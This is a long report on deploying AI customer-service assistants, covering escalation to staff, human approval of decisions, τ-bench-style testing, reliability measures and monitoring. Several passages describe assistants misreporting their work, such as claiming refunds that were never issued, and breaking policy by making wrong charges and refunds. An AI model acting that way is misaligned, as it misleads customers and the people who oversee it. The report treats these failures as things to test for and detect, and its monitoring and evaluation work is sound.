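The "experts" were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The drop among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions probably isn't (p = 0.016 after adjustment). Participants' actual accuracy didn't predict how they reacted, so self-rated skill seems to have mattered more than actual skill.

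Abstention apparently kept the experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. In the group with abstentions, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. This comparison uses only 182 decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires experts, who have to weigh each recommendation against their own judgement. Experts in the group with abstentions did report a lower mental burden, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6, while everyone else reported the same burden in both groups. But in the statistical model, the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. On two decisions where the AI abstained for one group, it told the comparison group to pick a particular good option, even if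 they had already chosen the other one. That could annoy people who are sure of their choice, though the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

The experiment took about 15 minutes, and its experts were online volunteers, not bankers or physicians. The advice was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether abstention also makes experts more willing to accept bad advice. Still, a hospital whose physicians ignore most alerts has some reason to try sending fewer. It should measure the effects on experienced and inexperienced staff separately, because averaging them could hide opposite effects.

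### What a good hand-over contains

When an assistant declines to answer, the customer needs a way to reach someone who can help. Suppose Mei Davis's return of a $54.04 water bottle goes wrong and the assistant passes her to an employee. A useful note would record that Davis confirmed her identity by email address and wants her money back because the lid leaks. It would also record that the assistant submitted a return at 14:02, that the order now shows "return requested", and that no refund has gone out. The employee also needs to know that the assistant told Davis the money would arrive within five days. Finally, the note would include her claim that another employee promised her free shipping last week, and the fact that the assistant found no record of that promise.

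With this note, the employee can continue where the assistant stopped and knows which promise to keep or correct and what to check. The list of actions should come from the log of tool calls, because an assistant that wrongly told Davis she had her refund may repeat the error to the employee if it writes the list from memory.

Many customers never reach an employee. For *Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder* (August 2026), the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond asked more than 10,000 panel members about their experiences and examined the customer service of 100 companies. Of the members who had used a chatbot, 71.2% said they got no answer or help from it, 17.7% got partial help and 10.3% got what they needed. Members of a consumers' association may be unusually critical, and the survey doesn't separate language-model assistants from scripted bots. The check of the companies,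 which depends less on opinion, found that 64 had a chatbot and that 34 companies didn't show in advance that a customer could get from the chat to an employee. Fewer than half of the chatbots always made it clear when they didn't understand a question or had no answer. The energy company Essent's chatbot does better, telling customers when it has no answer and offering to find an employee.

Context can also get lost between people. HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* retells an older complaint from the CFPB's files. A bank customer disputed a transaction by chat and was promised a provisional credit within 48 hours, but nothing happened. A second agent found that the first had never opened the dispute, made the same promise and couldn't provide a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was talking to a third agent. A shared record of the dispute would have shown at once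 that nobody had opened it.

Companies sometimes have a reason to make it hard for customers to reach a person. Entrepreneur magazine attributes endless chatbot loops to companies that measure success by how many customers they keep away from staff. Suppose two assistants each solve 700 of 1,000 problems. The first transfers the remaining 300 customers to staff, while the second transfers 100 and the other 200 give up. If the company counts conversations that end without an employee, the first assistant scores 70% and the second scores 90%, even though the second left 200 customers without help.

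Enough customers give up to distort such figures. The UK charity Citizens Advice studied people who had to deal with essential services, such as energy and banking, without access to a human adviser. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports that 44% of them had delays in solving their problem and 14% stopped trying. Counting the customers who come back about the same problem would catch some failures, but would miss people who have given up for good.

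Many customers find AI assistants helpful but still want access to a person. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026, 50% thought generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, while 87% considered being able to reach a person essential.

### When the employee takes over too late

The best field evidence on hand-overs comes from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. The company randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an assistant that handled standard requests while they continued to answer other customers. Workers had about three chats open at a time. A monitoring program handed a chat to the worker if the assistant could not handle the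 request or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also step in unprompted.

The researchers took 11,069 chats that the assistant had started and matched each one with a similar chat that a person had handled from the beginning. Customers rated the service from 1 to 5.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
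| Program escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear difference | −0.86 |

When the assistant handed over a chat because it had reached the limit of its abilities, the workers rescued the conversation, though this took some extra time. They did much worse when customers were already frustrated. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, although they showed about as much empathy as in other escalations. These hand-overs came late in the chat, after anger had built up, and Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little hope of repairing the damage.

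The matching can't fully separate the effect of a late hand-over from differences between customers. The program selected these chats because they were going badly, and some of these customers would have been angry with a human agent too, so the table probably overstates the harm. Pay may also have affected the results. Workers earned a quality bonus on their own chats, but their pay for the assistant's chats depended only on volume, so they had little financial reason to spend a long time with an angry customer.

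The assistant dates from 2024 and needed human help in 65% of its chats. A current one would presumably need it far less often. The findings about how workers behave are likely to hold for longer. A deployer can act on them by escalating after one or two failed attempts instead of waiting for signs of anger, and by paying staff properly for difficult hand-overs. Supervising the assistant also raised ratings for the chats that workers handled entirely themselves by 0.09 points, apparently because they had more attention to spare.

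### Approving decisions before they take effect

In escalation, a person takes over the work, whereas in human approval the assistant finishes it and an employee has to accept the result before it takes effect. Human approval is a stronger control than customer-confirmed submission in CXBench, but the employee has to find any errors without anyone pointing them out.

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 decisions on insurance claims and 300 are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 60% of the errors but also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions. The table compares them with hurried reviewers and with reviewers who trust the assistant and approve nearly everything. These numbers are also invented.

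| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 180 | 120 | 97 | 217 |
| Hurried | 30% | 90 | 210 | 97 | 307 |
| Trusting | 10% | 30 | 270 | 10 | 280 |

Careful review catches 180 of the 300 errors but reduces the total by only 83. At five minutes per decision, it takes 833 hours, or about ten hours for each of those 83. Hurried review leaves slightly more errors than no review. Reviewers who trust the AI do little harm and almost no good, but the insurer can still say that a person approved every decision.

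The lower catch rates are plausible. Automation bias affected even very experienced radiologists, who misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggested rating was wrong. The evidence on haste is more mixed, since time pressure didn't make people accept more wrong advice in the face-matching experiment. A deployer should therefore measure how often its own reviewers catch errors instead of assuming a rate.

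The same review can do harm when the assistant is more accurate. If the assistant makes only 30 errors in 10,000 decisions, careful reviewers catch 18 of them but overturn about 100 correct decisions, so errors rise from 30 to 112. To avoid this, reviewers would have to be much more reluctant to overrule the assistant, which is hard to do without also catching fewer errors, especially when errors are so rare.

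Reviewing fewer decisions for longer often makes more sense. Suppose fixed rules and confidence scores identify 1,000 risky decisions that contain 180 of the 300 errors. Spending ten minutes on each takes 167 hours, the same as spending one minute on each of all 10,000 decisions. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors and still overturn 1% of the correct decisions, 164 errors remain, fewer than with careful review of everything. This depends on picking the right 1,000, because nobody will review the other 9,000, which contain 120 errors.

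### Ben Green's objection

The researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such policies can make matters worse. Green found that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a wrong recommendation. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

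*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

Green would place the main check on institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the system.

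Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the diagnosis and warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. But they regard this as a design problem, and count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish, in order of difficulty, taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and getting better results than either the person or the AI could alone.

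The evidence fits that order fairly well. Taobao's workers took over technical problems without a loss of quality, physicians and radiologists often missed wrong advice, and people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. So Green's claim that people can't do the job seems too broad for hand-overs, but about right for much of the approval work that deployers rely on.

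Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct a single report, a developer look for errors that build up over weeks, and a compliance officer enforce legal duties. This is close to the institutional oversight that Green wants. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to assume a human reviewer is effective before anyone has measured what that reviewer catches. Green has the better argument here, because a deployer can measure it at modest cost.

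Another reply is that an institution can't foresee every case when it approves a system, so somebody still needs the power to make exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the system denied a person food, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal. A better review of the system beforehand would have helped, and so would an official at the counter with the authority to provide the food anyway.

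### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the assistant. If the assistant denies a claim because it overlooked a letter from the surgeon, the letter will also be missing from its summary of the case, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will find the denial reasonable. The reviewer should see the original file and the rule that applies, with the relevant passages easy to find. Reading these takes knowledge as well as time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the oversight role usually goes to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures.

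FedScoop points out that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement for human approval without the knowledge, time or backing to challenge the system. Paying reviewers for speed makes this worse. Requiring the same short explanation for approvals and rejections would at least keep approving from being easier than rejecting.

Without feedback, reviewers can't tell whether they are too trusting or too suspicious. Appeal results help, but they arrive months later and only for denials that somebody challenged. A deployer can also plant decisions it knows are wrong, provided it stops them before they take effect. It needs to plant a fair number, because a reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, while catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, or reviewers will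 only learn to spot the planted ones.

### Reviewing, reversing and compensating

For small, reversible decisions, approval beforehand may cost more than the errors. If an hour of work costs a shop $30, reviewing 10,000 refund requests for five minutes each costs $25,000. If the assistant gets 300 of them wrong and each error costs $54, the errors cost $16,200 in total. The shop would do better to let the refunds through and review a sample.

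Reviewing a random sample of 500 takes about 42 hours. The sample should contain around 15 errors, of which careful reviewers catch nine. Correcting nine of the 300 errors makes little difference by itself, but an assistant's errors often share a cause. If 200 of the 300 come from one outdated rule, about six of the nine will point to it. The shop can then correct the rule and search its log for the other 194 or so customers. Automated monitoring can widen the search. Relying on complaints instead would miss customers who gave up and those who got money they weren't owed.

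Finding an error is useful only while the deployer can still do something about it. For every tool it gives the assistant, the deployer can work out in advance how to undo the action and how long that will remain possible. A shop can cancel a return before the courier collects the parcel. An airline can get a cancelled seat back until it sells the seat to someone else, so a short delay before releasing the seat makes the cancellation easier to reverse. Giving a customer's address to a stranger can't be undone, so the deployer has to check disclosures before the assistant makes them.

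Reversing a wrong action doesn't always repair the harm. An airline that wrongly cancels a booking may restore it after the customer has paid for a hotel or bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere. Fair compensation covers that loss, and the employee who settles it needs to know what the assistant told the customer and when. A quick voucher from the assistant is a poor substitute, since the assistants that Ng and colleagues tested often offered money before identifying what had gone wrong.

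False answers need the same treatment as wrong actions. If a shop discovers that its assistant told 40 customers they had 30 days to return a sale coat, when the limit was 14, it can write to those who still have time and accept late returns from the rest. The shop can do this only if it keeps its conversations and can search them. Customers may need their own copy, because they have to show what the assistant promised if the company disagrees. Consumentenbond found that 35 of the companies it examined gave customers no way to save a conversation with the chatbot.

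## Testing assistants before release and monitoring them in use

A deployer needs to know how often its assistant makes mistakes before it can sensibly set a confidence threshold or decide which refunds an employee should approve. Tests with simulated customers give a first estimate before the assistant can harm real customers. Monitoring after release then shows the mistakes that the tests missed.

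### How a simulated-customer test works

Most current tests follow the design of *τ-bench*, which Yao and colleagues published in June 2024. In a task like Mei Davis's return, a language model plays the customer, using instructions that describe who Davis is and what she wants. The assistant gets the shop's policy and tools but not these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

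When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's records with the records that the correct actions would have left. If Davis also needed a piece of information, such as the size of the refund, the program searches the assistant's messages for it. The assistant passes only if the records match and its messages contain any information Davis needed.

Grading by records takes few resources, and a pleasant message can't raise the score. But the program doesn't check how the assistant reached the result, so it counts false passes like those in CXBench as successes. And when the policy forbids what the customer wants, the records should stay unchanged, so an assistant that does nothing can pass.

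The 2024 version has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues added the phone-company tasks, in which the customer operates a handset. Software builds these tasks by combining small faults, such as airplane mode being on, and checks that the listed fixes solve the problem. At release, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the phone-company tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%. Success rose by about 20 points when the assistant could operate the handset itself, so guiding the customer accounted for much of the difficulty.

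The third version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026. Barres and colleagues added spoken calls and the fictional bank from *τ-Knowledge*, and corrected errors in the older tasks.

The phone-company tasks are now nearly solved. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 at 94.7% on 3 October 2026. The model scored lower on the airline (76.7%), shop (69.9%) and bank (38.1%) tasks. Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* ranking with 80.2% on 22 October. The best score on the bank tasks was only about 51% on 1 December.

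A τ-bench score means little without the version and the setting. In April 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks test results, listed GPT-5.2 at 69.9% overall, while Sierra, the company behind the test, puts it at about 85%. The gap is probably due to Steel.dev's figure including the newer banking setting, since three older settings at 85% and banking at 25% average 70%.

### Succeeding every time

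τ-bench measures an assistant's consistency with pass^k, the probability that the assistant completes the same task in all of k independent attempts. An average success rate doesn't show whether an assistant that handles a request correctly once will do so again.

To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes and calculates

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester then averages it over the tasks. If an assistant succeeds in three of four runs, for example, those four runs form six pairs, and three of the pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the success rate would give 56%. That shortcut is too high on average, because an assistant that got lucky in four runs gains more from the squaring than an unlucky one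 loses.

Suppose two assistants each solve 75% of tasks on average. The steady one always solves the same three quarters and always fails the rest, while the erratic one has a 75% chance of solving any given task.

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass^1) | 75% | 75% |
| Succeeds in both of two attempts (pass^2) | 75% | 56% |
| Succeeds in all of four attempts (pass^4) | 75% | 32% |
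| Succeeds in at least one of four attempts | 75% | 99.6% |

The steady assistant is much easier to use safely because the deployer can find out which requests it fails and send those to staff. The erratic assistant can fail on any type of request, although a second attempt will often work if something detects that the first one failed.

Real assistants fall somewhere between always failing the same tasks and being equally likely to fail any task. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the bank tasks on average and 20.6% on all four attempts. The second figure would also be 37.4% if the model had performed the same way on every attempt at a task, and about 2% if its chance of success were the same on every task. So most of its failures were on particular tasks, but it was still far from dependable on many of the others.

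Assistants are less consistent on longer tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) varied the number of subject areas in a task and found that consistency, measured by pass^k, dropped sharply beyond three or four. A test of single requests may therefore be a poor guide to how well an assistant serves a customer who wants several things at once.

### Measuring reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power don't certify a system by its average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four properties from those fields:

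- Consistency is whether the assistant behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

The researchers defined twelve measures of these properties and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted airline tasks from τ-bench and tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work that involves browsing the web and using files. Each model did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways and deliberately made tools fail.

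**Outcome consistency** is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the assistant completed the task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady assistant would score 1 and the erratic one 0.25. With only five runs per task, however, chance pushes the score up. A task with a true success rate of 50% will average 0.2 instead of 0, and the erratic assistant will average 0.4.

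Outcome consistency counts repeated failure on a task the same as repeated success. On Princeton University's leaderboard for the airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most accurate assistant completed the task in 83.1% of its runs and scored 0.77 for consistency. Another completed the task in only 32.1% of its runs but scored 0.69, mostly because it failed the same tasks each time.

**The Brier score** measures predictability. After each task, the assistant states how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 1. The score is

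1 − the average of (confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An assistant that is 90% sure loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. Take an assistant that completes 75% of its tasks. If it always says 90%, it scores 0.79, and if it always says 75%, it scores 0.81. If it says 95% after every success and 10% after every failure, it scores almost 1. The measure therefore rewards an assistant both for being right about its average and for telling its successes from its failures.

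The leaderboard's most accurate assistant scored 0.87. It would have scored 0.86 by stating 83% confidence every time, so its confidence was about right on average but gave little help in choosing which conversations to pass to a person. This measure also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of it. An assistant that always states its own success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

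Reliability improved less than accuracy over the two years, rising moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The size of the gap depends on how one weighs the measures, since accuracy and the reliability score use different scales, and robustness to failing tools was already close to its maximum. But these issues do not easily explain the inconsistency between runs. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones.

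Rewording requests hurt the models' performance more than failing tools did. Some models can give a different result when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", so a deployer should test many phrasings of its most common requests.

The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the serious damage done by an assistant that behaves well 99% of the time.

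### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous policies

Errors in a test's answer key make its scores unreliable. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Amazon, checked τ-bench and found that errors in the tasks limited even a perfect assistant to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. Many of the simulated customers' instructions were also too vague, such as one to pay "with the credit card" when the customer had several on file. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.2% on the airline tasks, above the limit for the original tasks, presumably because OpenRouter used corrected ones.

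Princeton kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks for its leaderboard. It dropped tasks whose answer key had the wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the policy prohibited, as well as tasks that asked for flights on dates that had already passed. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models they show were more accurate on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set, and most were better calibrated. Errors in the answer key can worsen measured calibration because they make an assistant that is rightly confident look overconfident.

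Leaked answers inflate scores. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one set of airline results because the assistant's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test, according to Princeton's page *TAU-bench Airline*.

Some tasks have no single right answer because the policy is ambiguous. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 gaps in the airline's and shop's policies. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to upgrade their cabin. It doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. An assistant could defend either allowing this or refusing it, but the answer key accepts only one.

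Gaps like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Each model attempted every task four times.

| Model | Success on the seven affected tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-5 was the best of the three on the clear tasks and the worst on the ambiguous ones. Cao takes this as a sign that it scored low on the ambiguous tasks because of how it read the policy, not because it was less able. The evidence is thin, since GPT-5 made only 28 attempts at those tasks. Cao also confirmed the gaps partly by looking at tasks that assistants had failed, which makes low scores on the ambiguous tasks more likely. But τ³-bench had independently revised 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven ambiguous ones.

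Those revisions did not change the policy. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same upgrade rule, but the answer key allows the workaround in one and forbids it in the other. One clarifying sentence in the policy would settle whether the workaround is allowed, both in these tasks and in future ones.

The shop's policy had two gaps, but neither affected a score because the software closed them. For example, once an assistant changes an order, the order's status blocks further changes. A real deployer can use Cao's method on its own rules by looking for requests where repeated runs end differently and checking whether the policy determines the correct outcome. If it doesn't, a better model won't help, and the deployer's staff may disagree about the outcome too.

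### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of the customer, using all 165 shop and airline tasks from the original τ-bench. The assistant, GPT-5.2 throughout, completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, where a person might say only "I need help with a return". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. People complained when something went wrong, while simulated customers more often changed the subject politely. In a small trial, instructing one model to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

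Simulated customers also make mistakes, which can count against the assistant. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the original shop conversations, including critical errors in 12%. In the phone company conversations, where the handset limits what the customer can do, they found errors in 16% and critical errors in 6%.

The model that plays the customer also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A deployer that changes both the assistant and the simulated customer can't tell which change improved the score.

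Testing with a single simulated customer can also hide differences between groups of real customers. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the shop tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between the countries could be due to chance. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may have narrowed, but deployers can only find out by testing with people who talk like their customers.

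Simulation is still useful for comparing many versions of an assistant cheaply. Zhou and colleagues suggest then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of versions holds. Their participants were playing a role and had no money at stake, so even results from tests with people may differ from those with real complaints.

### Using LLM judges

Records can't show whether an assistant explained a fee clearly or gave a required warning, so testers often use an LLM judge to assess these questions. The judge gets the conversation and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. It can grade thousands of conversations overnight, but it also makes errors. The judges in Advani's study, for example, mistook confident endings for completed work.

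AI judges also give higher marks for service than customers do. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the human customers and GPT-5.1 to rate the assistant. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than the customers did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for whether the customer would use it again. The model gave slightly lower ratings than customers did for whether the task was complete.

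It is safer to use LLM judges only for questions that require interpreting language. In *SAGE* by Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), three LLM judges vote on questions such as what the customer wants and whether they are angry. Ordinary software then uses the written procedure to work out what the assistant should have done next, and compares that with what it did. The researchers tested 27 models in six service settings. Models often understood the customer correctly but chose the wrong action, and they stayed polite with hostile customers while getting the procedure wrong. A judge that graded only the conversation would have missed many of these errors.

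Before relying on an AI judge, a deployer should have people label a sample of conversations and measure how many bad ones the judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports such a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on records of assistants doing research tasks. The judge caught 54.8% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the sound runs.

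Suppose a shop's judge had the same rates, and 300 of 10,000 conversations were faulty. It would flag about 164 of the faulty ones and 504 of the sound ones, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. The shop would also think that 6.7% of its conversations were faulty, when the true rate is 3%. It can correct the estimate with

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate),

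which here gives (0.067 − 0.052) ÷ (0.548 − 0.052), or about 3%. The correction fixes the average but doesn't find the 136 faulty conversations that the judge missed. It also fails if the judge's error rates change, for instance because a new assistant writes more persuasively.

### Speech, noise and accents

On the phone, an assistant also has to recognize speech correctly. *τ-Voice*, part of τ³-bench, has 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks that a simulated caller presents aloud. The caller may have an accent, interrupt or call from a noisy street, and the line may drop parts of words. The same program checks the records in the voice and text versions, so their results are directly comparable.

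In the original experiments, voice assistants completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

Voice assistants have quickly narrowed the gap with text assistants. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice result rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 in April 2026. Most of the gain came from the xAI model, which reasons before it speaks. The best text assistants still scored about 85%.

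Many calls fail at the identity check. A caller spells out a name, and the assistant mishears one letter and can't find the account. Assistants also lose track of requests with several parts. If background noise drowns out a "yes", the assistant can ask for confirmation again and again. An assistant that guessed instead might cancel a booking without consent.

The test uses synthetic speech for its accents, and all the calls are in English. Sierra therefore treats the accent figures as indicative. A deployer whose customers speak several languages, or call from cars and building sites, will need its own recordings.

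### Monitoring an assistant in use

Tests before release cover only the requests that someone thought of. Deployers have several ways to find the others once customers start using the assistant, but each method misses some.

| Source of evidence | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations | Any error that a careful reader can spot | Most rare errors |
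| Claims compared with records | A refund that the assistant announced but never issued | A wrong action that the assistant reported accurately |
| Repeat contacts | Problems the assistant left unsolved | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong refusal |
| Complaints | Harm that customers noticed | Errors in the customer's favour |
| Reversals by staff | Wrong cancellations, charges and refusals | Decisions that nobody challenged |

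Only a random sample gives an unbiased error rate. If reviewers find 15 errors in 500 conversations, the rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 4.9%. A rise to 4% the next month would probably be due to chance. Reviewers should also read a separate sample of risky conversations, such as those with large refunds, but including these in the error rate would make the assistant look worse than it is.

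Software that runs overnight can compare the assistant's claims with the records for every conversation, a check Advani recommends for high-stakes actions. It can also look for refunds where the log contains no "yes" from the customer. Cuadron and colleagues found that steps which change records made up only 14% to 18% of an assistant's steps but were by far the best predictors of failure. This is partly a result of how τ-bench scores runs, since it fails any run whose final records are wrong. Those steps are still a sensible place to start checking, because they include the ones that move money.

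To count repeat contacts, the deployer has to link a customer's chats, calls and emails. Otherwise someone who gives up on the chatbot and phones the next day will be counted as a success. Reversals are useful because an employee has already looked at the case. If staff restore 40 cancelled bookings in a week instead of the usual five, something has probably changed.

An incident log should record what the assistant said or did, the versions of the model, instructions and policy, how many customers were affected, and what the deployer changed. It should also include near misses, such as a payment blocked by a spending limit. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting and analysing incidents as other safety-critical industries do, and setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an assistant leaves a pilot. The deployer can also turn each incident into a test task to check whether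 later versions of the assistant repeat it.

The deployer should rerun its tests after every change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the policy. Borkakoty and colleagues found that even a change of tone can affect how often an assistant grants refunds. A change of policy also makes some of the answer key wrong, so somebody has to update the key before rerunning the tests.

Small tests are likely to miss a moderate drop in performance. If a new model lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%, the deployer would need about 680 test conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming the conversations are independent. Running fifty tasks four times each gives only 200 conversations. Using the same tasks for both versions helps because some of the variation between tasks cancels out. The deployer can also release the new version to a small share of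 customers first and keep the old one ready.

Monitoring software also needs retesting when the model changes. Dubey trained a failure detector on the normal behaviour of one model and used it on another model doing the same tasks. The detector did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of the runs that had no failure. Retraining it on the new model raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.89. A deployer that switches models without recalibrating the detector could lose effective monitoring when new errors are most likely.

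### Why satisfaction and closure rates mislead

Satisfaction scores and the share of conversations closed without staff are the easiest figures to collect, and many companies report them first. They measure service and cost but are poor measures of safety.

Customers usually rate a conversation before they know how it turned out. Someone who has just heard that a refund is on its way has no reason to give a low score, even if the assistant never issued it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check of the records, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their overall ratings hardly differed between the two groups of conversations.

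Some of this disagreement comes from errors in τ-bench's answer key, and some from things the records don't show, such as a tedious conversation that ends correctly. Even so, a deployer that saw only the ratings would have learned almost nothing about whether the assistant had left the records correct.

Satisfaction ratings can favour the wrong behaviour. A customer will probably be happier with a refund the policy forbids than with a correct refusal, so a deployer who adjusts the assistant to raise its ratings may cause it to give away more money. Ratings can also miss harm to people who weren't in the conversation, such as someone whose address the assistant disclosed to a stranger.

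The closure rate has a similar fault, since it includes cases where the customer gave up. Combining it with repeat contacts helps, as in T-Tech's trial, but both measures miss wrong refusals that customers believe. These customers don't come back or complain, and may even give a good rating for a quick answer. The deployer will find the error only if somebody who knows the rule reads the conversation.

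### Catching failures while a conversation runs

Reviewing a conversation after it ends can't stop an error made during it, such as a wrong refund, so researchers have started to look for signs of failure while the assistant is still working.

Dubey compared two approaches that don't need a second language model. A statistical monitor learns what normal runs look like, including the order of tool calls and the content of the results, and raises an alarm when a run differs. A simpler program uses the tool results to recalculate any total the assistant states, and checks that the assistant made every required call.

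| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating totals and checking for required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

A second set of runs gave similar results for the simpler program, with no false alarms in 64 sound runs. Together, the two sets are consistent with a true rate of false alarms of up to about 2.3%, which would mean about 230 unnecessary interruptions in 10,000 conversations. The simpler program also works only if the calls a task requires are specified in advance. And it can't detect a wrong price that a tool returned, because the assistant's total will agree with that price.

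Dubey then used the alarms to repair runs. The software returned the assistant to the last point where it had gathered facts and let it try again. This fixed 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for simply trying again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Telling the assistant only which check it had failed worked better than giving it more detail.

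The main experiments used small open models on research tasks, and the researcher had planted many of the failures. The statistical monitor did poorly on failures that arose naturally. The simple checks look more promising for customer service, where sums and required steps are common. But retrying is safe only if the assistant has not changed anything yet. If it has already issued a refund, retrying could issue another.

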